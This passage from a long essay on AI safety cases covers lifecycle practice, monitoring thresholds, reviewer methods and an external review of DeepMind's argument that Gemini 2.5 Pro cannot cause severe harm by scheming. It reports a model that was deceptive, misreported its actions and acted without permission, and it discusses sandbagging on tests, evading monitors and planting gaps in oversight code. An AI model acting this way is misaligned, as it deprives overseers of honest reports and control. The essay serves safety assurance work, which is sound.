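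Starting early also lets a company keep the records its safety case will need, a reason that doesn't depend on any comparison with aircraft. One of Apollo's four claims is that training did not reward subversion. To let Apollo test this claim, OpenAI is providing checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), training data and records of interventions during training. If OpenAI had not kept these, testing the finished model could not fully replace them.

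The engine comparison is weaker on what good development can prove, because engine makers understand fairly well how a design change will affect the engine, while AI developers often don't know what a change in training will do. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Presumably nobody at OpenAI set out to make the model more deceptive, and testing revealed the problem. A careful record of well-meant training decisions would not have been good evidence that the model was honest. The York example, which sorts the evidence into development, deployment and post-deployment, does include tests, but a safety case for a model has to rely more on late tests than one for an engine.

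Their criticism also fits Buhl and colleagues less well than a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, while Buhl and colleagues tell developers to start sketching the safety case when they plan a training run. The York authors acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discuss these steps, though only briefly.

They also object to the AI Security Institute's proposal for a separate pre-training safety case, because splitting the argument hides how choices at one stage affect the next. But a company has to decide whether to train a model before it has any evidence about the finished version. It can support that decision without splitting the argument by keeping one document and saving a fixed version of it at each decision point.

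The York paper builds its example from published research, not from one developer's model. The example shows what a safety case that starts in development could look like, but not whether starting early makes models safer. The argument for starting early is that a late start would lose options and records. That is enough to justify it, because a sketch of a safety case takes so little work.

### The order of work

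Suppose a company wants to train a model and offer it to anyone with an account, using a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons.

The people writing the safety case first specify the decision it will inform and its scope. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to list which later changes the case covers and which would require a new version. For example, the company might decide that its case covers small repairs to the filter, but not connecting the model to laboratory equipment.

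Before training starts, the safety case's writers sketch the argument they hope to make. The sketch is most useful for showing what is missing. If the argument will depend on the model not knowing certain virology, somebody has to filter that material out of the training data now. If it will depend on reading the model's reasoning, the training team must avoid teaching the model to hide its reasoning. In the nuclear industry, the regulator often comments on early drafts, so the writers learn about a missing argument while they can still fix it.

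Each claim should then have one named person as its owner. The safeguards lead might own the claim that at most 1% of harmful biology requests get past the filter. She would collect the evidence, answer the challengers' questions and, after release, watch for signs that the claim has become false. If three departments own it jointly, each can assume that another is watching.

Owners collect evidence throughout training and testing. They should keep the results that count against their claims, and record which version of the model and the filter produced each result. The version matters because a company may continue training a model after testing it, and a test of an earlier version may reveal little about the version customers will use.

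The authors also list their assumptions and known doubts as they go. Safety engineers use a hazard log for this, and may link it to a tracking system that assigns someone to reduce each unacceptable hazard. BAE Systems had a list of open hazards for the Nimrod, but nobody made sure that the right people closed them. So each doubt needs an owner and a deadline. If a doubt is still unresolved at its deadline, the authors should pass it to the reviewers, clearly marked as unresolved.

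Next, the authors freeze a version of the safety case, because challengers can't test an argument that changes while they read it. The frozen version should identify the exact model, filter settings and access rules. If the company keeps training the model during the review, each owner has to say which results still apply and why. The company should keep the frozen version after release so that an incident team can see what the authors assumed.

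### What should reopen a safety case?

A safety case goes out of date even if nobody changes the model. Buhl and colleagues recommend updating it at regular intervals, in response to particular events, or both. In the example, the people writing the safety case could decide in advance which claim each kind of event would put in doubt.

| Event | Claim in doubt | What its owner should do |
|---|---|---|
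| New jailbreak | The filter stops nearly all harmful requests | Try the jailbreak on the current filter and find out who has already used it |
| Better scaffolding | The model is below the capability threshold, with room to spare | Repeat the tests with the new tools and see how much of the buffer is left |
| Wider access | The users and connected systems pose little risk | Assess the new users, or whatever the model can now reach |
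| Incident | Any claim that the incident contradicts | Trace the failure through the argument and look for other claims that share the assumption |
| Expiry date | All of them | Renew each claim with current evidence or withdraw it |

The company should also decide before release what happens to the model while the authors repair the argument. Otherwise its staff may spend a week debating how serious a jailbreak is while customers keep using a model whose safety case has failed.

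*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes an assurance plan that sets out what staff will do continuously, periodically and only after certain events. Staff monitor the system's performance and operating environment. They also collect information about complaints, failures and regulatory changes separately, because a dashboard only covers problems that somebody expected.

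### Tying monitoring to individual claims

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, who is also one of the York critics, coined the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case that engineers keep revising as evidence comes in from operation, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) credits their work with first connecting safety monitoring to specific changes in the argument. Under this approach, staff know which claim a measurement bears on and what they have to revise if it changes.

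The UL 4600 standard for autonomous vehicles requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that reveal possible violations of a safety claim. Engineers can choose what to measure by working backwards from the safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which analysts list the challenges that could arise in operation and link each one to the claim it would undermine. These challenges are defeaters that nobody has observed yet, and monitoring is meant to detect them if they occur.

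For example, if the filter lets through at most 1% of harmful requests, a check of 1,000 harmful requests should find about ten successes or fewer. Even if the true rate is exactly 1%, chance will produce 15 or more about 8% of the time, and 20 or more about once in 300 checks. The owner could therefore agree before release to investigate at 15 and reopen the safety case at 20. Setting these numbers in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad month after release.

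It also helps to separate doubt due to bad results from doubt due to a lack of results. Subjective logic, a form of probability theory, does this by dividing an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common version, after r observations in favour and s against,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. With 49 observations in favour and 49 against, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is 0.02. If the starting assumption is neutral, the probability is 50% in both cases, but the owner needs to collect data in the first case and fix the system in the second.

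For frontier AI, monitoring is most useful for checking claims about common events. A filter may face thousands of harmful requests a month, so its owner will soon learn whether it works, provided the checkers can recognise the requests that got through. If a new jailbreak fools both the filter and the checkers, the monthly figures will look excellent even though harmful requests are getting through. For rare catastrophes, monitoring can still show that the risk has gone up because a claim the safety case relied on has turned out to be false. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* also focuses on changes in risk.

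When a claim fails, the writers may not have to redo the whole safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes software that traces which claims a change affects in an assurance case for automated driving. The software redoes the directly affected claims first. If their results stay the same, the claims that depend on them may not need redoing.

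This would save a lot of work when a company replaces a filter, since the capability tests would still be valid. It would save much less after further training, which could alter any of the model's behaviour, so the owners would have to treat nearly every claim about that behaviour as directly affected.

### Cost, speed and AI-assisted drafting

*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes safety cases in established industries that run to several hundred pages and can take several months to produce and maintain by hand. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. At that pace, a team that wrote each safety case from scratch would still be working on one when the next model was ready.

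The outside assessment of OpenAI gives some idea of the labour involved. Apollo has assigned six people for four months to assess four claims, or six person-months per claim. These claims are difficult, and a pilot is likely to be slower than routine work. But the figure excludes the time spent by the people who wrote the claims and gathered the original evidence.

Buhl and colleagues separate the cost of managing risk from the cost of documenting it. If a company already does the testing it has promised, a safety case mostly adds the cost of documentation, which may be modest. If the extra cost is very high, the company may have been skipping much of that testing.

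Reusing parts of earlier safety cases reduces the work further. Successive models often share a filter, a security system and terms of access, so safety case writers can carry over the sections on those if they check that nothing relevant has changed. Templates also help. The AI Security Institute distinguishes a sketch, which is a best guess at the argument for a particular system, from a template, which is a rough argument that writers can fill in for their own system. But writers may fill in the blanks without asking whether the argument still fits. For example, a template for an inability argument is no use once the model has the dangerous ability. The York researchers make a related point when they object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards.

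The other remedy is to release models less often. OpenAI says that its new requirements, including safety cases, slow its releases. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, besides delaying its next pre-training run, will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Two weeks isn't long enough to write a serious safety case from scratch, but it might be enough to finish one started before training.

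AI systems could also do some of the writing. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) uses AI agents to draft assurance cases, and its industrial use case is compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. *LLMs as Judges* turns rules for reviewing assurance cases into formal conditions, then uses them to prompt a language model to do the review. Other researchers have language models propose defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to tell the good ones from the bad.

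Even excellent results on conventional systems would not show that this is reliable for frontier AI. A language model may be good at noticing that a claim has no evidence attached but poor at judging whether a biology test measures the right thing. An unfounded objection wastes a few minutes of an expert's time, whereas a plausible but false claim in a draft may go unnoticed until release. Companies therefore have more to gain, at less risk, from using AI to look for objections than to write the argument, as long as people keep looking for objections themselves.

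A drafting model from the same family as the model under review may also share the faults that the safety case is supposed to rule out. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was not always honest about which actions it had taken, so a model like that should not keep the record of which tests were run.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) labels each claim in advance with the cost of renewing its evidence. After a change, it sets priorities by cost and importance to safety, using automated tools for low-impact claims and manual review for high-stakes ones. A frontier AI company could sensibly divide this work in a similar way. Software could rerun routine tests and flag results from an old version of the model, but the owner of any claim whose failure could invalidate the whole argument should still read the evidence herself.

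## How does a reviewer test a safety case?

The people who write a safety case usually believe its conclusion, so a reviewer is most useful when she tries to prove them wrong. Leveson, an MIT critic of safety cases, recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe.

The reviewer first checks which decision the safety case is for and what it covers, because otherwise she may spend weeks attacking a claim that isn't in it. She then checks whether the subclaims imply the conclusion, lists the defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and reproduces some of the evidence. She also works out for herself how the system could cause harm, rather than relying on the list in the safety case. Finally, she builds the best argument she can against the conclusion and judges how much doubt is left.

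In April 2026 a team led by Stephen Barrett published a review that went through most of these steps. It examined the safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Together they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. Unlike METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, they had little contact with the developer. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

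### Claims, arguments and evidence

A reviewer needs to see which statements in a safety case support which others. Barrett's team used Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation with three main parts. A claim is a statement about the system, its users or its surroundings. Evidence is data that bears on a claim. An argument connects evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one.

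*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the notation with an invented safety case about cyberattacks. One claim in it is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims, about monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown, support this one. Even if the three stages add up to seven days, the conclusion follows only if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. In CAE, authors write that assumption into the diagram as a side-claim, so a reviewer can see it and ask, for instance, who would be on duty at a weekend.

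Authors also often replace a claim they can't check with one they can. In the same example, they infer that an AI-enabled attack wouldn't cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, because no past attack of a new type has. Reviewers should examine these substitutions closely. Safety cases for AI models depend heavily on them, because authors use test results to predict how a model will behave outside the test.

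Defeaters come in three types, and each needs a different repair. Suppose the developer has successfully rehearsed its emergency shutdown.

| Type of defeater | Example | What the authors would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: evidence that the claim is false | A real shutdown took three weeks | Change the claim or the system |
| Undermining: a reason to distrust the evidence | Nobody recorded when the rehearsal started | Collect better evidence |
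| Undercutting: the evidence is sound but doesn't support the claim | Staff would hesitate in a real emergency, when a shutdown costs money | Find a better argument, or a more realistic rehearsal |

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, builds and tests a safety case in three stages. The safety case's writers first make a positive case, in which every step is logically valid and the evidence is strong enough to treat the lowest-level claims as true. They and others then make a negative case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and trying to resolve them. Finally, they record the remaining doubts and assess whether these are small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby call the goal indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

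Bloomfield also co-wrote the 2026 review, so the reviewers were judging DeepMind by a standard one of them had helped create. Some of the review's findings, such as missing side-claims, are only breaches of that standard. They make an argument harder to check, but they aren't reasons to think Gemini is dangerous. The most serious findings would apply whatever notation the safety case used.

### DeepMind's argument

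Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. Their argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is a model's ability to get around oversight unnoticed, and situational awareness is its ability to find and use relevant facts about its deployment. DeepMind made an inability argument, which relies on what a model can't do, so the company didn't have to show that its model was well intentioned.

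DeepMind supported the first premise with published work on deceptive AI and a comparison with human employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. For the second premise, it ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth evaluation, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion and then remove the traces.

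Barrett's team thought DeepMind's argument was better than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They praised DeepMind for setting out the argument's structure, open-sourcing the evaluations and listing some of the defeaters itself. That openness also gave the team much more to criticise than a typical model card would have.

### Which decision, and which system?

The team began with the scope, and found that DeepMind had left several important terms open.

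| Term | What was unclear | Why a reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | How many deaths, or how large a loss | Without a threshold, nobody can say what would count as a counter-example |
| The AI model | Whether it includes tools, memory and scaffolding | These can give the whole system abilities that the model alone lacks |
| Internal deployment | Whether the users are DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees | Across Google, the model might touch Search, Android and Google Cloud |
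| Top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness | Where each level begins | A test can't show that a model is below an undefined level |

The team had to supply its own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. In another paper, DeepMind had left the exact threshold for society to decide. That may be right in principle, but anyone writing a safety case still has to say what they are claiming.

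The main claim also differed between the text and the diagram. In the text, DeepMind usually wrote about severe harm "via scheming", and in the abstract it called the models "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm. In the diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned, and did not mention scheming. The team understood the broader wording to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

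DeepMind expected the safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but set no measurable conditions under which it would lapse. The omission matters because the model was supposed to lack abilities that are commercially useful. A good assistant needs to plan, understand its situation and model what other people believe, so Google would have been working to improve these abilities while the safety case was in force.

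The team couldn't tell whether the safety case had informed the release decision or was purely research, because Google's documents contain conflicting evidence. In the model card, Google cites the safety case and says that an experimental version of the model had not reached the alert threshold, the level at which Google takes a closer look. This suggests that the safety case informed the decision. But in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, Google describes its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and illustrative, and sets no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them. The framework came out after the model card, so it doesn't establish what information Google's decision-makers had at the time.

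The answer affects how much the criticism should count. Barrett's team judged the safety case by the standard it thought right for a deployment decision, and faulted DeepMind for providing no hazard log, no targets for reducing risk and no estimate of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. DeepMind might never have meant to provide these if it was writing a research paper. The review is good evidence that the safety case couldn't justify a release on its own, but it doesn't show that Google relied on the safety case.

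### Do the subclaims imply the conclusion?

DeepMind's argument is logically valid. If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. Barrett's team objected to the claim that the model lacks at least one of these abilities, because the guidance for CAE discourages arguments that need only one of two claims to hold. The team's stronger objection was that severe harm may not require both abilities. A stealthy model with little situational awareness could still cause it if somebody put the relevant facts in the prompt. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either ability can be enough, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

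The result depends heavily on whether the safety case requires the model to lack both stealth and situational awareness, or only one of them. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that her doubts are independent. She should be 96% confident that it lacks at least one of them, but only 64% confident that it lacks both. The test results are the same in each calculation, and testing the model can't show which requirement is correct.

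Two members of the team then went through every element of the argument, taking one branch each and criticising each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters and said DeepMind had already noted ten of them. For example, DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might act too fast for human overseers, that economic pressure might weaken oversight, and that its human comparison data were limited and noisy. It maintained that the argument would still hold for the near future, but did not estimate these risks or explain why they were acceptable. Somebody still has to resolve these doubts or decide to accept them, as with the Nimrod's open hazards.

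The team also found that DeepMind had attached evidence directly to claims without an argument in between. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the York researchers criticize a template for cyber safety cases for the same reason: evidence alone supports its claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks. This omission matters because the argument would explain why a model that fails a laboratory test would also fail in the real world.

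### Other routes to harm

The first premise depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett's team looked for counter-examples and put forward two. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. In both cases a single bad change got through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

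The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the team's own threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, whereas a scheming model would cause harm on purpose. Still, they show that oversight doesn't reliably stop dangerous changes. A saboteur would need the change to look like an honest mistake only until somebody approved it. That takes some stealth, but probably less than the top human level, so the examples are a good reason to lower DeepMind's threshold.

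A reviewer should also trace her own routes to harm, preferably before reading the list in the safety case, because that list may limit what she thinks of. The team looked for routes that didn't need stealth or situational awareness, the two abilities DeepMind had tested. In one scenario, an engineer gives an AI coding agent access to systems close to the live service. The agent changes some settings and submits them with a plausible summary. The automated checks pass and a colleague approves the change. When traffic varies as it ordinarily does, the new settings trigger a cascading failure in Google Cloud that takes down payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The team judged that the agent would need only the ability to write and modify code, though stealth and situational awareness would help.

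This scenario counts against DeepMind's safety case only if DeepMind meant the main claim as the diagram states it, that the model could not cause severe harm. It doesn't contradict the version in the text, because it involves no scheming. DeepMind could therefore answer the objection by narrowing the claim in the diagram. But then no part of the safety case would cover an outage like this, and Google would need another argument that one won't happen.

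In other scenarios, a model helps write the monitoring software or the scoring code for safety tests and leaves small gaps that a more capable successor exploits months later. The gaps could be deliberate, or they could appear because staff have come to trust the model and check its work less. The team thought deliberate gaps had low to moderate but rising plausibility, and that gaps from reduced checking were highly plausible without strong oversight. A small group produced these scenarios and ratings by brainstorming about a company it couldn't see inside, so they are useful as a list of questions for Google but not as estimates of risk.

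### How strong is the evidence?

A reviewer can't rerun every test, so she should choose the ones whose results would weaken the argument most if they were wrong. She also has to check that the model version, prompts, tools and pass marks match those in the safety case. DeepMind had published its evaluations, so an outsider could have rerun them, but none of the steps Barrett's team lists involved doing so. The team examined the design of the tests, the published results and the literature DeepMind cited.

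A reviewer can check whether the sources cited in a safety case support its claims. DeepMind cited a paper by Ngo and colleagues to support its claim that a misaligned model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. The same paper discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The other sources showed that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but none established that danger begins at the "basic" level.

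The team then asked of each result whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Two of the five stealth evaluations did well on this test: the one about covering tracks and one in which the model tried to get forbidden content past a monitor. Others were less informative because a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to stealth, such as poor planning. In an evaluation of models' ability to sabotage people's decisions, models swayed the decision undetected 35–56% of the time, which if anything counts against relying on human oversight.

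The eleven evaluations of situational awareness were less varied than they looked. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The team estimated that the suite amounted to about three distinct tests. Barrett and colleagues' earlier paper gives a formula that explains why this matters. If a first result E₁ already supports claim C, a second result E₂ multiplies the reviewer's confidence in C by

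P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

If the second test nearly repeats the first, she expects the same result whether or not C is true. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and the second result adds almost nothing. A different kind of test could add much more.

The team found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks or the particular kind of awareness DeepMind measures. It found only weak support for the broader claims that the model lacks these abilities in deployment. The tests mostly examined the model alone, in single sessions, but the language model is only one of eleven components in the team's sketch of a deployed system, which also includes memory, tools and human reviewers. Even if a model can't identify where it is running on its own, its prompt or notes saved in an earlier session may supply that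 information.

### What if the model knows it is being tested?

All of this assumes the model was trying to do well. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. A poor score then sets only a lower limit on what the model can do.

A model that fails a test on purpose can greatly weaken the evidence from that test. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails the test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails it 10% of the time. The model without the ability is 9.5 times as likely to fail, so a reviewer who initially thought both cases equally likely should be about 90% confident after a failure that the ability is absent. Now suppose that half the time a model with the ability recognises the test and fails on purpose. It then fails 55% of the time overall, which lowers the ratio to 1.7 and the reviewer's confidence to 63%.

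More tests may not solve this. If the capable model is equally likely to recognise all of the tests or none of them, the ratio stays below two however many failures the developer records.

DeepMind's problem was also circular. A model needs some situational awareness to realise that it is being tested, and some stealth to fail convincingly. The tests of these abilities are therefore most trustworthy for models that lack them, and DeepMind was using the tests to establish that its models lacked them. DeepMind had listed sandbagging and evaluation awareness among its defeaters, but according to the team, DeepMind took no measures against them and gave no argument for ruling them out.

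One of the team's main findings was that there was no proof the model wasn't sandbagging. Nobody knows how to provide such a proof for a frontier model, so requiring one would defeat every inability argument based on behavioural tests. A reviewer can reasonably ask instead whether the developer tried to draw out hidden abilities, whether anyone examined the model's internal workings, and whether its behaviour in logs from ordinary use matches its behaviour in tests. None of these checks would be conclusive, but they would provide different kinds of evidence, and a model might not be able to fool all of them in the same way.

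Critics also complain that tests can make models look more dangerous than they are. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who wrote that most papers on scheming "skip basic scientific rigor" and interpret cherry-picked results. A reviewer should therefore check a test that seems to show scheming as carefully as one that seems to rule it out.

### Building a counter-case

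A long list of defeaters can be hard to use because it mixes trivial objections with fatal ones. Barrett's team therefore combined its most promising objections into three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm.

The team's first counter-case was that DeepMind's evaluations couldn't support the company's conclusion. It combined six objections, including sandbagging and the narrow range of tests, and the team thought any one of them would be sufficient if it was strong enough. One objection applies to all testing of systems whose internal workings nobody understands. Safety engineers typically want the probability of a severe failure to be around 10^-9, and no known method can establish that through such testing alone. By the 3/T rule, it would take about three billion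 failure-free trials that were representative of real use.

The team also built a counter-case against relying on human oversight, which is central to DeepMind's argument. DeepMind had not described who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. An AI system can produce more than people can read, and many copies of it can make the same mistake at once. Reviewers also get tired and start to trust the system. If DeepMind can't show that its staff would oversee a model at least as well as they oversee each other, it has little basis for saying that the model would need top human-level stealth.

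The remaining counter-case was that no amount of product testing is enough without evidence about the company. Reviewers would also need to know how Google controls changes to its models, whether the model could tamper with the software that tests it, and who has the authority to stop a release. These are fair questions, but they apply to almost any safety case built on tests, and Google may have good answers that DeepMind didn't include. They are a better reason to ask for more documents than to doubt the conclusion about Gemini.

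A counter-case is easier to make than a safety case, because DeepMind needed every essential step to hold, while the challengers only needed to show that one failed. This is reasonable as long as the burden of proof lies with the developer. But it also means that a competent team will nearly always find something to object to, so a decision-maker should ask which objections would change the decision.

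### How confident should the reviewer be?

Once the authors have answered what they can, the reviewer has to state how much doubt remains. One way is to give a probability that the argument supports its main claim. This is separate from any probability stated in the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sun all day, and her record may show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time.

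When the estimated risk is very small, the quality of the argument behind it can matter more than the estimate itself. Suppose a safety case concludes that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below one in ten million, and the reviewer is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, she thinks the risk could be one in a thousand. The 5% chance of a bad argument then contributes a risk of 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit in the safety case.

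High confidence in a safety case is hard to reach because small doubts add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated that a reviewer would have to be 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the whole, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. They got the same answer by adding the doubts, because seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. With 70 components, the reviewer would have to be about 99.93% sure of each. Few people can honestly claim to be that sure of a forecast about AI. Independent lines of support for the same claim would ease the problem.

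Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some methods for calculating confidence gave implausible results, and that their inventors usually gave examples of the methods but didn't test whether they worked. In another study, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one had a positive view.

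Bloomfield and Rushby think their method avoids most of this criticism, because their calculations are cautious and they apply them only to arguments that reviewers have already found valid and sound. But they say the resulting figures mean little in absolute terms, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or find its weakest part. They concede a lot here, because someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether a figure of 95% can be taken literally.

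Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates less subjective by having several language models act as an expert panel. Other people can repeat this procedure and see how it reached its figures, which is an improvement on relying on one engineer's intuition. But the estimates can still be wrong, and the models may all overlook the same things.

By 2026 Barrett's team had stopped publishing numbers for the strength of evidence and instead used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The team said the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them think harder, but the results were not directly useful to them. The team never assessed confidence in DeepMind's main claim because too many defeaters were still unresolved.

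Rough calculations seem the right use of numbers for now. They can show a reviewer that her confidence in the whole case doesn't match her confidence in its parts. They can also help authors decide which defeater to tackle first. Barrett and colleagues suggest weighing how much damage each defeater would do, how likely it is to be valid and how much work it would take to resolve. But an executive who receives only the figure "95%" will probably learn less than one who hears which two claims the reviewers trust least, and why.

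### What the reviewers recommended

Most of the team's recommendations to developers follow from the trouble it had. Developers should state which decision the safety case supports, define the system and its surroundings, and supply their own analysis of how it could cause harm. They should say which parts of the argument are weakest, what would invalidate it, and why they accept any remaining doubts. If some evidence must stay secret, they should say that it exists, explain its role, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

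The team also wants the company to be the named author of any safety case that supports a deployment decision, because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism when individuals are named. Each claim can still have a named owner inside the company.

The most useful advice for reviewers is to work alone first and compare notes afterwards, so that the first person to speak doesn't set the agenda. Barrett's team did this, and its members' combined first impressions already included many of the problems they later documented. The more experienced members found more of them. The team spent much of the remaining time building things that DeepMind hadn't provided, such as a model of the system and an analysis of the risks. It says that with closer contact with DeepMind, it could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material. A company in a hurry could therefore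 have a few experienced people read the draft independently for several days and return it at once if the main claim is undefined.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved on its tests in this area but was too inconsistent to reach the relevant level, and gave few details.

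Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, a few days before the review, introduces a formal level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it has enough of both that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The framework now defines stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds like a much lower bar than top human-level stealth. Once a model reaches the level, Google will periodically assess the residual risk, including from high-risk internal uses.

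These changes address some of the team's complaints, whether or not the review influenced them. But Google requires a safety case only at its higher, critical levels, not at the new one. And if Google finds that a model has reached none of its levels, it treats the risk as acceptable for further development and deployment. The finding that a model lacks stealth and situational awareness can therefore still help clear it for release, and Google doesn't have to write that argument down in a form a reviewer could test.

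## How independent should the challengers inside a company be?

The outside team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case kept its distance from the company and spent much of its time reconstructing things that Google's staff could have explained. Reviewers inside a company have the opposite problem. Buhl and colleagues describe a trade-off between reviewers' independence and their time and expertise. An internal safety team knows the models well, but it works alongside the people who want to release them. An ethics board is further from the project, but its members may have less time and less hands-on experience.

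Buhl and colleagues don't say where between these two a company should look for its reviewers. They want different parts of the company to write, review and stress-test the safety case. Ideally the reviewers would understand both frontier AI and risk assessment, have time to study a case in depth, and have access to the model and the power to demand information. A new review body could start by giving advice and gain the power to make decisions once it has built up expertise.

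### What a second reviewer adds

A company can also use more than one reviewer, and then it matters whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose a safety case contains a flaw that should stop the release, and each of two reviewers has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If each reviewer misses the flaw with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

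P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss the flaw is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%. Adding the second reviewer therefore reduces the chance of missing the flaw by only half as much as adding an independent one would. These inputs are invented for illustration.

Shared evidence can produce a correlation like this. Suppose that about 18% of the time the flaw doesn't show up in the documents the company gives its reviewers, so they all miss it. The rest of the time, each reviewer independently has a 15% chance of missing it. Each reviewer then misses the flaw 30% of the time overall, and two reviewers both miss it 19.5% of the time. A third reviewer reduces that to about 18%, and a hundred more would barely change it, because they would all be reading the same documents. Two independent reviewers would do better than all of them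 together. The effect is smaller if flaws range smoothly from obvious to nearly invisible, but it still takes seven reviewers with this correlation to beat two independent ones.

Shared incentives can have the same effect. If all the reviewers lose a bonus when a launch slips, they may all read an ambiguous test result the same way. So before a company hires another reviewer, it should ask whether that person will see different evidence or have different incentives. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite research on teams by Hollenbeck and colleagues, which suggests that, all else equal, members whose recommendations are uncorrelated add more to a team than members who closely agree.

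The same arithmetic applies to the trade-off between distance and expertise. A reviewer from elsewhere in the company who knows much less about the model might miss the flaw 60% of the time. But if her errors are independent of the first reviewer's, the two of them miss it only 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of the time, which is slightly better than adding a second expert who shares the first one's blind spots. The second expert becomes the better choice only if the distant reviewer misses the flaw more than 65% of the time. This supports pairing a close reviewer with a distant one, provided the distant one does the work, unlike the Nimrod's independent adviser, which signed off without reading the reports.

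### The Three Lines Model

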